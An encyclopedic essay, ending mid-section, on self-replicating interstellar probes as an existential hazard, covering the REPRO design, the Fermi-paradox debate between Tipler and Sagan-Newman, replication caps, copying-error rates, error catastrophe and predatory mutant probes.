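# Runaway self-replicating interstellar probes as an existential hazard

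## How a self-replicating probe would work and multiply

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds working copies of itself from the material it finds there and sends the copies on to further stars. Nobody has built one. The idea appeals to people interested in exploring the Galaxy because a civilisation would pay for only the first few machines. It alarms others because makers may be unable to call back a machine that no longer needs their help. Runaway replication is copying that continues past the limits the makers intended and that they can no longer stop. Since the early 1980s, scientists have argued over whether it could threaten the makers, other civilisations or the usable matter of an entire galaxy. With no probe to examine, they rely on engineering studies, population models and the fact that astronomers have never found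 one.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to reproduce. A machine that builds from a description of itself has to carry that description, so the description would seem to need to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using a single information tape in two ways. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, explains that a building unit reads the tape as instructions and constructs whatever machine the tape describes. A copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes these three units, the product is a second complete machine with its own tape, able to repeat the process. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins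 and copying it when they divide.

In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes the building unit as a universal constructor, which can read the description of any machine, build that machine and switch it on. It replicates when the description it reads is its own. Von Neumann could have achieved plain copying more simply, but according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he wanted machines that could evolve, which requires that a change in the stored description pass to the offspring. A spacecraft built on this scheme would also be able to evolve, even if its engineers did not want it to, unless something else in the design prevented it.

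### The REPRO design

One version of the scheme assumes a supply of ready-made parts, but a probe at an unfamiliar star must make its own, which is most of the engineering problem. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) quantified that problem with a design called REPRO. The design was based on Daedalus, a 1978 British Interplanetary Society study of an uncrewed craft that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light years away. REPRO has to stop at its destination, which requires an enormous launch mass of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fusion fuel, for a payload of about 1,000 tonnes. It reaches 12% of the speed of light after four years of thrust, coasts for 43 years and brakes for another four.

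The probe then parks beside a small moon of a gas giant, because the planet's atmosphere holds the fuel and the moon holds the metals. A 443-tonne package called the seed lands on the moon and grows over 500 years into a factory of about 346,000 tonnes. Thirteen kinds of robot mine, refine, assemble, haul, repair and inspect, while balloon-borne plants extract helium-3 from the planet's atmosphere. The factory then takes another 500 years to build one new REPRO, including a new seed. Building the factory first is much faster than having the original seed build the new probe directly, which Freitas calculated would take 390,000 years.

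The saving comes from exponential growth. While the seed machines make more machines of their own kind, the rate of growth is proportional to the mass already there, so that

M(t) = M₀ exp(Xt)

where M₀ is the mass of the seed and X is 6.66 per 500 years, or about 1.3% a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by X: 0.693 × 500 / 6.66, which comes to about 52 years. Five centuries contain nearly ten such doublings and multiply the mass by roughly 780, which takes 443 tonnes to 346,000. After that the factory turns to building probes, and its output becomes linear, at one every 500 years.

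Freitas also considered what would happen if the only change were that the seed kept growing for longer. After two growth periods instead of one, the factory would weigh 270 million tonnes and build three probes every two years. After three, it would build about 1,200 a year and use up the entire moon in 33 years.

The moon, 100 km across, would supply only about 40,000 probes, because REPRO consists largely of materials that are scarce on moons. Each probe contains 560,000 tonnes of hardware, but the miners have to dig 60 billion tonnes of ore to get it, about two thirds of that for molybdenum alone. This demand for ore is not an inherent limit on replication. Freitas pointed out that designers could choose more common elements and cut the probe's mass or its replication time by a factor of ten or more.

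### From one star to a whole galaxy

Thirty-seven doublings turn one probe into 137 billion, more than the number of stars in the Galaxy by lower estimates. If each doubling took REPRO's thousand years and travel took no time, the probes would reach that number in 37,000 years. But a craft moving at 12% of light speed would cover less than 4,500 light years in that time, and would need more than 800,000 years to cross the Galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years across.

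Population growth is exponential only locally. Once probes have occupied the nearby systems, the only new raw material lies at the edge of the region they have reached, so the speed at which that edge advances limits the population's growth. The number of stars within reach still rises fast, but much more slowly than repeated doubling would produce. It increases roughly with the cube of the distance at first, and with the square once the region is wider than the Galaxy's disc is thick.

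Stopping to make copies slows the expanding frontier further. If every REPRO went only to the next star, six light years away, and spent a thousand years there, crossing the Galaxy would take about 17 million years. Freitas estimates about 10 million years for exploring the Galaxy. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, modelled a better plan, in which a probe sends its offspring to different regions, some far away. Each probe makes a fixed number of offspring, m, and replication stops after a fixed number of generations, G, so the total is 1 + m + m² + … + m^G. Ten offspring per probe and six generations give 1.1 million probes. At a tenth of light speed, replicating probes outperformed ordinary single-star probes in searches of more than about 1,000 stars, and outperformed every non-replicating strategy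 in the study beyond about a million stars. Making the copying ten times faster raised the number of stars explored by a factor of only ten to a hundred, as one would expect if travel distance limits the speed of exploration.

The danger from a runaway probe depends partly on timescale. Such a probe could strip a moon within two thousand years of landing, but filling the Galaxy would take a million years or more.

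### Tipler's inference from the missing probes

A million years is still very short compared with the age of the Galaxy, which is around ten billion years. This is the root of the Fermi paradox, the tension between the time extraterrestrials have had to reach us and the lack of any sign of them. Michael Hart gave the paradox an influential form in 1975. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, he started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from elsewhere on Earth. Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* gives his estimate that starships travelling at a tenth of light speed could cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or in two million if the crews stopped to settle along the way.

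The physicist Frank Tipler proposed using self-replicating machines instead of crews. In *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1980), he reasoned that a civilisation with von Neumann machines would need to pay for only a few probes, enough to ensure that one copied itself successfully in another system. He wrote, in a passage quoted on the site Quotewise, that such machines and present-day rockets could explore or colonise the Galaxy in "less than 300 million years", for less than the cost of running a radio beacon for several centuries. Tipler argued that if any other civilisation had done this, its probes would be here, and he concluded from their absence that no other intelligent beings exist.

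The timing is the most robust part of the argument, because probes could spread across the Milky Way in less than the age of the Earth even under very different assumptions. Tipler later assumed probes travelling at 90% of light speed and a century per copy, and estimated 3 million years, The Independent reported. The astronomer Jason Wright, whom Centauri Dreams cites, assumed probes no faster than Voyager and estimated 2 billion years. David Kipping has since argued that probes able to cross the Milky Way that quickly could go on to other galaxies, according to Universe Today's *David Kipping has a new take on the existence of advanced life*.

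The weaker premises are that somebody would build the probes and that we would have noticed them. Tipler's supporters argue that it would take only one civilisation to build them, but Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would take the risk. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, notes that spacecraft have examined only a small part of the Solar System closely enough to find a ten-metre object, and that surveys of the Moon exclude artefacts on the surface but not buried ones. We could easily have missed a single quiet probe. A population that turned moons into factories would be much harder to overlook, so finding no probes is stronger evidence against runaway ones than against controlled ones. This evidence is still limited, because we would not exist to look for probes if a runaway population had consumed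 the Solar System early on.

### How near the engineering is

Tipler also assumed that full replication is possible. Engineers have so far built only machines that assemble copies from prefabricated parts. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, judged complete replication out of reach with the technology of the time. They proposed a probe of under 100 kg that would mine asteroids and print about 70% of its own equipment, mostly structure and mechanical parts, while its chips, sensors and solar cells would come from Earth. They thought such a probe could fly within ten years, though only inside the Solar System. It could not multiply without limit, because each copy would need chips from Earth. They named AI, 3D printing in low gravity and asteroid mining as the bottlenecks, and of these AI has advanced most since. Ellery is much more optimistic and calls self-replication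 a near-term capability. He favours the simplest technology that will do each job, so that common lunar minerals and some asteroid metal can supply nearly everything. He projects that a 10-tonne seed factory on the Moon, copying itself every six months, would become 1.5 million factories in 13 generations, or six and a half years. This is roughly correct if each factory makes two more per cycle and keeps running, since three to the thirteenth power is about 1.6 million. But the six-month cycle is an assumption, a thousand times shorter than REPRO's 500-year building phase, and nobody has yet demonstrated one full cycle from raw rock to working copy.

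### Three routes to an existential hazard

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines existential risks as outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A disaster from which humanity could recover does not qualify, however terrible. Applied to any civilisation, the definition makes an existential hazard something that could end that civilisation or permanently destroy most of its potential. A probe that ruins one uninhabited moon falls far short of that. Self-replicating probes could meet the definition in three ways, which differ in what has to go wrong.

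The simplest way for replication to run away is faithful copying without a working limit. Designers can build in a replication cap, which limits how many times a probe or its line of descendants may copy itself, such as G in Valdes and Freitas's model. If they leave the cap out, set it too high or build one that fails, the total number of probes can be ruinous even when each one performs exactly to specification. Freitas considered the material needed for REPRO, his self-replicating probe, negligible because a gas giant's atmosphere holds enough fuel for about ten trillion of them. He is clearly right for a line that stops at a hundred offspring, but a line that does not stop would reach ten trillion after only about 43 doublings. He also doubted that neighbouring civilizations would be relaxed about even one REPRO, and expected humans to see an alien REPRO as one of the physicist Freeman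 Dyson's "technological cancers loose in the Galaxy".

Even a safe original design could become dangerous through mutation, a lasting change in a probe's stored design or instructions that passes to its copies. Most mutations would do nothing or break the machine. But a probe with a mutation that disabled the cap on replication would leave more descendants than its siblings, and its line would soon outnumber the safe probes. Freitas expected little evolution in the first waves of probes but imagined machine predators and prey later on.

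Finally, probes may destroy on purpose. Their makers may have built them as weapons, like the berserkers in Fred Saberhagen's fiction, which hunt down life wherever they find it. Or the probes may choose destruction themselves, since running a factory for centuries, light years from any instructions, requires a good deal of independent judgement. Ellery accepts that a probe's AI must be capable enough to replicate yet constrained from doing harm.

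Bostrom considered deliberate misuse of microscopic replicators on Earth a greater concern than accidents, because engineers have many ways to prevent accidents, such as making the machines depend on a rare chemical, sealing them in, or designing them so that almost any mutation is fatal. Only the last of these transfers easily to a probe, which is designed to use whatever materials it finds in the open. He also doubted that accident and intent would stay separate in practice, since states that want replicators as weapons may accept risks of accident that a careful engineer would refuse.

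## The argument that such probes should never be built

Frank Tipler presented his case to a wide audience of physicists in a magazine column in April 1981. In March 1982, *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' replies in Physics Today, included a letter from Gregory Benford, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, and science fiction writer. Benford doubted that releasing self-reproducing machines was "a smart move". He expected them to mutate, because no template guarantees a perfect copy and cosmic rays would keep altering the stored instructions. Altered machines might compete with their makers for raw materials in other systems, or one might malfunction, return home and try to destroy the biosphere. He thought a society able to plan research a thousand years ahead would foresee these dangers and take precautions, either to protect its own interests or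 to leave later life enough material for industry.

Benford guessed that the makers of the machines would keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is 3.26 light years), rather than never build them. He imagined thousands of these "spheres of self-interest" in the Galaxy, with little overlap, but did not explain what would hold a mutating machine inside the boundary. Two thousand such spheres, with radii of 200 to 300 parsecs, would cover between a third and three quarters of the Galaxy's disc, so Earth would have a good chance of lying inside one.

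### Sagan and Newman's version

In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman published "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", whose title was a jab at Tipler. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), they thought that treating humans as the only technological species violated the Copernican principle, the assumption that we occupy no special place in the universe.

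Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, calls their case the "voluntary refrainment" argument. As he retells it, a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out their makers' world, or to break any reasonable limit on reproduction and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) adds the step about extraterrestrials: they have already reached the conclusion that humans will reach once they have the technology, which is that building such probes would be suicidal. Put together, these accounts give an argument in four steps:

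1. Unchecked copying would consume a galaxy's matter.
2. No limit on copying is reliable enough to trust.
3. Any prudent civilisation would recognise this.
4. So no civilisation builds the probes, and their absence does not show that we are alone.

The argument has been influential. Wiley complains that later models of galactic exploration left self-replicating probes out altogether, citing this paper among others.

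### How much of a galaxy the probes could consume

The Galaxy contains roughly 10⁴¹ kg of ordinary matter. To turn all of it into copies, a thousand-tonne machine would have to multiply by 10³⁵, which takes about 116 doublings. This would take about 116,000 years at a thousand years per doubling, as in Freitas's REPRO design, or about 116 years at one year per doubling. Neither figure includes travel, which would take REPRO more than 800,000 years. According to Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler did. Faster copying would strip each planetary system sooner, but travel time would still limit how quickly the probes spread between systems.

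Probes also could not consume everything. A machine like REPRO can use rock, metal and the atmospheres of giant planets, but it cannot mine a star. The Solar System's four rocky planets together have about six millionths of the Sun's mass. A population would also have to stop replicating when it ran out of any one essential element. Alex Ellery, a space engineer who works on self-replicating machines, said in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* that the machines could spread like a virus, "but only so far as there are resources available".

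The argument holds even if probes cannot use the matter in stars, because civilisations depend on the small rocky fraction that probes could use. Moons and asteroids are easier to exploit than planets, since launching from them takes far less fuel, so a runaway population might leave living worlds alone for a long time and take only the material that their inhabitants would need to expand. If that loss were permanent, it could still meet Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, because it would destroy most of those civilisations' potential.

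### Can engineers build a limit that holds?

According to Wiley, Tipler's original paper conceded that probes might mutate, but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight. They could build restrictions so deeply into the design that any mutant would fail before it began operating. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a number calculated from all the stored instructions, might be enough. A new probe would repeat the calculation before starting up and shut down if the result differed from the one on record. However, the check is part of the same instructions, so an error that made a probe skip it would let every later error through as well. Wiley also defends Tipler by citing how rarely human cell divisions lead to cancer and how intelligent he expects advanced probes to be.

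NASA was considering how to control self-replicating machines in the same years, though for factories on the Moon. A 1980 summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), devoted a chapter to them. The chapter's section on how to begin, *Realization*, recommended a first mission close to Earth, partly to save money and partly so that people could intervene if necessary. The study team thought autonomous replicators less practical on Earth, and possibly undesirable there, for social and ecological reasons.

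von Tiesenhausen (1982), in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, a NASA memorandum, divided the control of such factories into levels. A single factory's control system has the basic task of keeping that factory fully functional, and this normally overrides everything else. Control over numbers belongs to the level above, which manages a whole field of identical factories. It sets the rate of growth, ends growth when the field reaches its planned capacity and reprogrammes any factory that has picked up copying errors. The factories also draw their electricity from a central supply, so an operator could presumably stop a faulty one by cutting it off.

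Safeguards that depend on outside supplies or control would not work for an interstellar probe. It arrives alone, with its own power supply and no higher level of control, and an order from home takes years to reach it. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) thinks only one of two safeguards he had proposed earlier would suit such a probe. He rules out kill switches that withhold a centrally supplied resource, but keeps codes that detect and correct errors in a machine's stored instructions. Any limit on copying would also have to be on board the probe.

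### How a replication cap works

Ellery's cap imitates a limit in animal cells. Telomeres are repetitive stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes. They get a little shorter each time a cell divides, and once they are too short the cell stops dividing. Human cells can divide about 50 times, a number known as the Hayflick limit.

In Ellery's design, a machine keeps its instructions in magnetic core memory, an old, radiation-resistant technology that stores each bit in a tiny magnetic ring. A tail of blank cells leads into this memory. Before copying itself, the machine physically removes one cell from its tail. It then builds blank memory for its offspring, with a tail of the same shortened length, and copies the instructions into it. Parent and offspring both begin the next generation with one cell fewer, and copying ends when the tail runs out. Ellery prefers removing a cell to lowering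 a number in software because the physical method is more robust. A second counter limits each parent to a fixed number of offspring per generation, normally two.

If every machine makes r offspring per generation and keeps running, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)^i

With two offspring per generation, a tail of 13 cells allows about 1.6 million machines, and a tail of 24 allows 282 billion, enough for every star in the Galaxy. (Ellery's paper gives 424 billion, which does not follow from the formula.) Each extra cell triples the final population, so a small mistake in choosing the length would greatly change the number of machines even if the mechanism worked perfectly.

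Ellery worries most about the second counter. He thinks the tail would be reliable if each machine made only one offspring per generation. To make two with identical tails, the machine has to run a loop. If the counter that ends the loop sticks, the machine keeps producing offspring without shortening its tail again, which Ellery compares to cancer.

A simple model shows how little the tail would then help. Suppose that the fault passes to the copies, that the tail starts with 13 cells, and that every machine with any tail left makes one copy per cycle indefinitely. The tail still limits each line of descent to 13 generations, but it no longer limits how many copies each machine makes. After t cycles, the number of machines k generations removed from the founder is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), and the total is the sum of these from k = 0 to 13. After 100 cycles, that comes to about 8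 quadrillion machines if the raw material lasts, compared with a maximum of 1.6 million under the intact cap.

A mutation could also affect the tail itself. Most tumours get around the Hayflick limit by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and Ellery reports that it is active in 85 to 90% of human tumours. A probe would already carry the equivalent equipment, since it has to make memory cells for its offspring. If an error caused it to give every copy a full-length tail, the count would restart each generation and the line would never reach its limit. An error that shortened the tail would only end the line early. The correctly capped probes would stop replicating on schedule and leave the remaining material to the mutants.

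Ellery wants several layers of protection. The last would be a dormant computer virus that activates if a machine starts building a third offspring in one generation. It would rewrite the machine's neural networks so that they could do little except output their own settings, which would leave the machine unable to build anything. The virus's trigger has to count offspring independently. If it relies on the same counter that normally limits replication, and that counter sticks, the limit and the virus both fail.

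A clock could replace the generation counter. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists an expiry date among the features a designer could give a replicator, with an internal counter measuring a fixed period. If each probe passed its clock reading on to its copies, the expiry date would limit how far the probes spread as well as how many there were. At 12% of light speed, a limit of 8,000 years would keep the entire population within 960 light years of home, which is about the range Benford had in mind. But a copy whose clock restarted at zero would escape this limit too.

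*Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* presents Ellery's cap as an answer to Sagan's objection. Ellery himself is more guarded. He doubts that runaway copying is realistic and says he works on it partly to reassure people, but he also finds that counting mechanisms "are vulnerable to cancerous runaway". Tipler seems right that engineers could make a runaway far less likely than in an unprotected design, but Sagan and Newman also seem right that no known design rules it out. A prudent civilisation would want to know how often errors get past all the safeguards and how many copies it will make.

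### Would everyone refrain?

Even if building the probes would be reckless, someone might still build them. The scientist and novelist David Brin, whose paper *The Great Silence* (1983) reviewed the controversy over the missing extraterrestrials, called this idea the principle of non-exclusiveness. As Centauri Dreams explains it, alien species will not all behave the same way, and only one needs to decide to send probes.

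The force of this objection depends on how many civilisations there are. If each of N civilisations has an independent chance p of building the probes, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

when p is small. With a thousand civilisations and a 1% chance for each, the odds against universal restraint are about 23,000 to one. Wiley assumes that between 100,000 and 10 billion societies have arisen in the Galaxy, counting each colonised system separately. Even at the bottom of that range, a 95% chance that nobody built the probes requires a building rate of about one in two million or less. Wiley himself assumes that at least a tenth of societies would send them and that each mission would reach at least 1% of the Galaxy, which puts a hundred or more probes in the Solar System today. His inputs are guesses, and I would not put much weight on the hundred probes, but restraint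 clearly has to be almost perfect to explain their absence from a crowded galaxy.

Some letters to *Physics Today* suggested reasons other than fear why the rate might really be that low. The radio astronomer Frank Drake objected to treating whatever is possible as inevitable. He calculated that launching one fast probe would take as much energy as the United States produces in a century, and thought any civilisation would rather improve its own planet. Tipler replied that a slow probe would cost only 3 to 30 billion dollars. Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher responding to the 30 billion dollar figure in Tipler's original column, doubted that a species would spend so much on a project that would bring no return for ten thousand years. He could easily believe that the chance was below one in ten billion. If it were exactly one in ten billion, and Wiley's highest estimate of the number of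 societies were correct, the probability that at least one society would build the probes would still be 63%.

These calculations treat each decision as independent, which a defender of Sagan and Newman can fairly dispute. The arithmetic of exponential growth is the same everywhere, so all civilisations may come to fear runaway probes. Morris Jones, an Australian space analyst, suggests something similar in SpaceWar's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical*. But knowing about a danger does not reliably stop people from creating it. One reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that nuclear weapons are suicidal too, yet states built tens of thousands of them.

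A shared technical obstacle would explain the absence of probes better than a shared fear would. In *Practical Von Neumann Machines and the Fermi Paradox*, Jones (2017) criticizes the debate for generally ignoring how hard the machines would be to design, build and operate. If full self-replication is impossible, even reckless civilizations could not build the probes, and prudence would not help explain why they are missing.

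Ellery considers self-replicating machines so economically useful that no civilisation is likely to forgo them, and *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) goes further, claiming that any technologically capable species will develop them. This claim about alien behaviour is as sweeping as Sagan and Newman's, and Brin's objection does not depend on either.

*Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth, 2022) reaches a more moderate conclusion. After considering growth rates, propulsion, the size of the initial machinery and the motives of both makers and machines, Ashworth thinks the probes are likely to emerge from interstellar exploration and could spread across the Galaxy if initial conditions are favourable. Yet he regards their absence from the Solar System as only a weak constraint that still allows for one or a very few industrial civilisations.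 This is consistent with the formula above, which gives a 73% chance that none of three civilisations builds the probes if each has a 10% chance of doing so. Restraint can therefore explain the missing probes if civilisations are very rare, but Sagan wanted to defend the view that the Galaxy has many.

Robert Freitas's argument, like Sagan's, allows for many civilisations, but it doesn't assume that they all refrain from building self-replicating probes. In a 1983 paper that Centauri Dreams quotes, he argued that observations rule out only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative, highly-observable technology". Millions of others could exist unseen, and some might have sent out probes that stopped copying themselves when they were supposed to.

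Sagan and Newman cannot easily accept this help, because it relies on the caps they distrust. Their argument depends on caps being unreliable, since a prudent civilisation would otherwise have much less reason to refrain from building probes. But if caps are unreliable, a single careless civilisation should have filled the Galaxy with conspicuous machines. The absence of those machines suggests that careless civilisations are very rare or have not had enough time. The argument therefore also requires that no careless civilisation has ever had the means to build such probes.

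The danger of building the probes does not depend on what extraterrestrials do. *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes* (Cooper 2014) treats it as a question for humans, who may one day send out probes with harmful as well as beneficial consequences. Sagan and Newman could be right that the probes are too dangerous to build but wrong that every civilisation refrains from building them. A civilisation that refrained would then avoid being destroyed by its own probes but remain exposed to everyone else's. It would also give up the cheapest known way to explore the Galaxy, so its restraint may be hard to sustain even when the reasons for it are good.

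## Copying errors and predatory mutants

The computer scientist Michael Arbib imagined machines that would reproduce each time they had travelled a set distance from home. Freitas and Merkle quote his early question, "What if they start to mutate?" The danger depends on how often changes in the stored design get past the checks and on what the changed machines do next.

### How many errors get through

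Freitas planned for copying errors when he designed REPRO. He assumed that each kilogram of machinery takes about 10,000 bits to describe, so the probe and its factory together need about 9 × 10¹² bits. The seed carries this description in six separate memory stores. Three stay near the factory, and robots bury the other three on the far side of the moon, where an accident at the factory cannot damage them. To read the description, the factory's computers compare two stores and consult a third if the two disagree. Before launching a new probe, they copy the description into its six blank stores, comparing at least three of the old ones as they do so.

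Freitas called the chance of damage to the same position in two stores "exceedingly small". That is true of any one position, but each store has nine trillion positions, and a probe for every star would mean about 10¹¹ copies. If each bit in a store had, for example, a one in a billion (10⁻⁹) chance of being wrong by the time the factory copied it, a single store would pass on about 9,000 errors. A best-of-three vote fails only where at least two stores are wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁹)², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, per bit. That makes 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ undetected errors per copy, or about one in every 37,000 copies, for a total of 2.7 million errors over 10¹¹ copies.

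A best-of-five vote gets a bit wrong only if three of the five stores have that bit wrong, which has a probability of about 10 × (10⁻⁹)³. This lowers the expected number of errors over all 10¹¹ copies to about 0.01. REPRO already carries six stores, so it could use this stricter vote without extra memory.

An error that survives the vote goes into all six of the new probe's stores, so later votes cannot detect it. Most such errors would be harmless or fatal to the copy, so the risk depends on how many bits could disable a safeguard if they changed. With best-of-three voting, the expected number of errors that break a replication cap over the whole Galaxy is 0.003 if the cap depends on 10,000 bits and 0.3 if it depends on a million. Designers therefore have good reason to keep a cap simple.

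These figures cover only random, independent damage. A burst of radiation could hit several stores at once, and a fault in the equipment that compares the stores could corrupt the result. Voting would also preserve any mistakes in the original design. A real design would probably fail more often than the best-of-five figure, and adding more stores would not fix these problems.

### Is a runaway probe less likely than cancer?

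Wiley argues from biology that the risk of a runaway is tiny. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of copies needed to explore the Galaxy, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that even if engineers did no better than evolution, the risk of a runaway somewhere in the Galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. An American's lifetime risk of cancer is roughly 40%, which would put the risk of a runaway at four in a million.

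The comparison assumes that copying a probe is no more likely to start a runaway than dividing a cell is to start a cancer. This is reasonable for stored information. REPRO's description is about 700 times as long as the human genome, but a cell makes roughly one uncorrected error every two divisions, far more than the voting example allows.

The analogy is weaker on what happens after an error. A cell usually needs several mutations before it becomes cancerous, while a poorly designed cap could fail after one. The immune system also destroys many abnormal cells, and a body with trillions of cells can easily lose them. A probe has no comparable external check, and scrapping a doubtful offspring would waste centuries of work. Wiley expects an intelligent probe to recognise a badly abnormal offspring, which would help as long as the parent's own judgement was sound. But evolution refined the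 body's defences over hundreds of millions of years, and no engineer could test a probe through 10¹¹ copies before launch. Biology shows that very low failure rates are possible, but a first design might not achieve them.

### Losing a stop rule does not require evolution

Freitas expected little evolution in the first probes. He took a typical mutation rate for genes, about one in a million per generation, and estimated that significant evolution would need about a million generations. At a thousand years per generation, that would take a billion years, a hundred times as long as he allowed for exploring the Galaxy.

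He estimated a much shorter time for probes that exchange designs, as animals do through sexual reproduction. Two probes could land on opposite sides of the same moon, compare their memory stores and build two offspring together. They might also edit the designs deliberately. Significant evolution could then take 1,000 to 10,000 generations, or one to ten million years, soon enough to happen during the first exploration of the Galaxy.

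These estimates concern the slow accumulation of useful changes, but a probe can lose a stop rule through a single copying error, and a large population gives that error many chances to occur. If a cap failed at Freitas's rate of once per million copies, 10¹¹ copies would include about 100,000 failures. A population capped at 1.6 million, the limit set by Ellery's 13-cell tail, would still include one or two. Good error correction could make the failure rate far lower, but the slowness of evolution offers no protection, because a probe that loses its stop rule can already do everything else it needs to do.

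### Error catastrophe

Probes could also get worse with each generation even if their stored design stayed perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that this would stop them from spreading far. He started from a problem in cell biology. Ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein, so faulty ribosomes can build even faultier ones. In mathematical models of this process, the error rate settles at a stable value if accuracy is above a critical level, as it does in living cells. Below that level, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

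Probes build the machines that build the next probes, so small faults in cutting, welding and measuring could accumulate in the same way without a single bit of the design changing. Kowald illustrated this with a simple model in which a probe's working condition after n generations is

S(n) = qⁿ

where q is the fraction of function that each generation retains. The time needed to make a copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

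where S_d is the condition at which copying becomes impossible and k sets the overall speed. As S approaches S_d, copying takes longer and longer. Kowald assumed a 5% loss per generation (q = 0.95), failure at 10% of the original condition and a first copying time of 500 years. Copying stops after 45 generations. With stars five light years apart and probes moving at 1% of light speed, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The probes never get beyond 225 light years.

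This limit is very sensitive to the assumed loss. At 1% per generation the probes would reach about 1,150 light years, and at 0.01% they could cross the whole Galaxy. Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe that avoids the decline, but he thinks nobody would want to, because greater accuracy means more rejected parts, more inspection and slower copying, while makers with finite lives want results soon and gain little from distant stars. This claim about motives has to hold for every civilisation, as does Sagan and Newman's argument.

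Ellery replies that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail, a point he takes from Ashworth. This is correct if failures are scattered among the probes. A probe that attempts two copies and loses 5% of them still leaves 1.9 working offspring on average. But in Kowald's model all the probes in a generation deteriorate together, so eventually none can reproduce. Ellery's other suggestion, precise measurement and calibration, addresses this problem better. A probe could check its tools against a physical standard such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, which is the same at every star and does not wear out. Each generation would then build to the original specification instead of inheriting its parent's inaccuracies. Freitas similarly suggested using the protected memory stores to rebuild a factory from scratch once its defects became fatal.

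Some recent engineering doubts favour Kowald's view. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) suggests that ageing materials, and the difficulty of making every necessary material on site, may be what limits such machines. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) gives the example of making parts from metal powder, which avoids melting the metal but still requires long, very hot furnaces with heat-resistant linings that the probe must also make. Ageing would matter most for slow probes that spend 10,000 years or more in transit, far longer than REPRO does.

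Even if Kowald is right, error catastrophe would protect distant civilisations much better than it would protect the makers, because it limits how far the probes travel and the makers live at the centre of the affected region. If each probe makes two copies, one probe becomes a million in twenty generations, which take 29,000 years including travel. Worn equipment would presumably also make more mistakes in copying the stored design, so a line of probes might be most likely to lose its safeguards as it declined towards extinction.

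### Probes that feed on other probes

A mutant might also start using other probes as raw material. In a 1982 letter to Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that this would happen "sooner or later", because other machines would be rich and accessible sources of material. They assumed that designers would include "sibling or species recognition" to prevent cannibalism, and thought the only real question was how long it would take to break down. They argued from thermodynamics that a perfectly reliable system would need infinite energy, but this doesn't establish whether the breakdown would take a thousand years or longer than the age of the Galaxy.

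Another probe is an attractive source of material because it contains, already refined, the scarce metals that REPRO's miners would otherwise have to extract from vast amounts of ore. A probe might not need any new ability to become a predator, since it already has the equipment to take in metal and make parts from it. It may only need to stop recognising other probes as its own kind.

In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that predation might keep probes from filling the Galaxy. As Wiley describes their argument, mutant probes would abandon exploration to hunt the remaining probes, and a food web might develop in one corner of the Galaxy while the original mission stalled.

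Wiley objects that the predators could not catch their prey. Probes at the frontier move outward at full speed, and one probe cannot realistically intercept another between stars. Predators also have to stop and copy themselves, so they would not close the distance. If a predator arose on the eastern side of the expanding population, it could never stop the probes heading west. It might keep the originals out of the region behind it, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow". Predators could enclose the originals completely only if they arose independently in many places around the home world, and he thinks mutation is too rare for that.

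Wiley's objection assumes that predators take as long to copy themselves as their prey do, but a supply of refined metal might let them copy much faster. If a predator travelled as fast as REPRO but needed only 100 years at each star instead of 1,000, it would spread seven times as fast. Starting at the frontier, it could reach the far side of the population by the time the frontier's distance from home had grown by a third. The objection seems right for slow predators, but not for predators that save most of the time spent on mining.

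### The predator-prey equations

Catching the prey does not mean eliminating them, because predators that kill too many run out of food. Ecologists describe this with the Lotka-Volterra equations. If R is the number of prey and P the number of predators, the simplest version is

dR/dt = b_R R − d_R R P

dP/dt = b_P R P − d_P P

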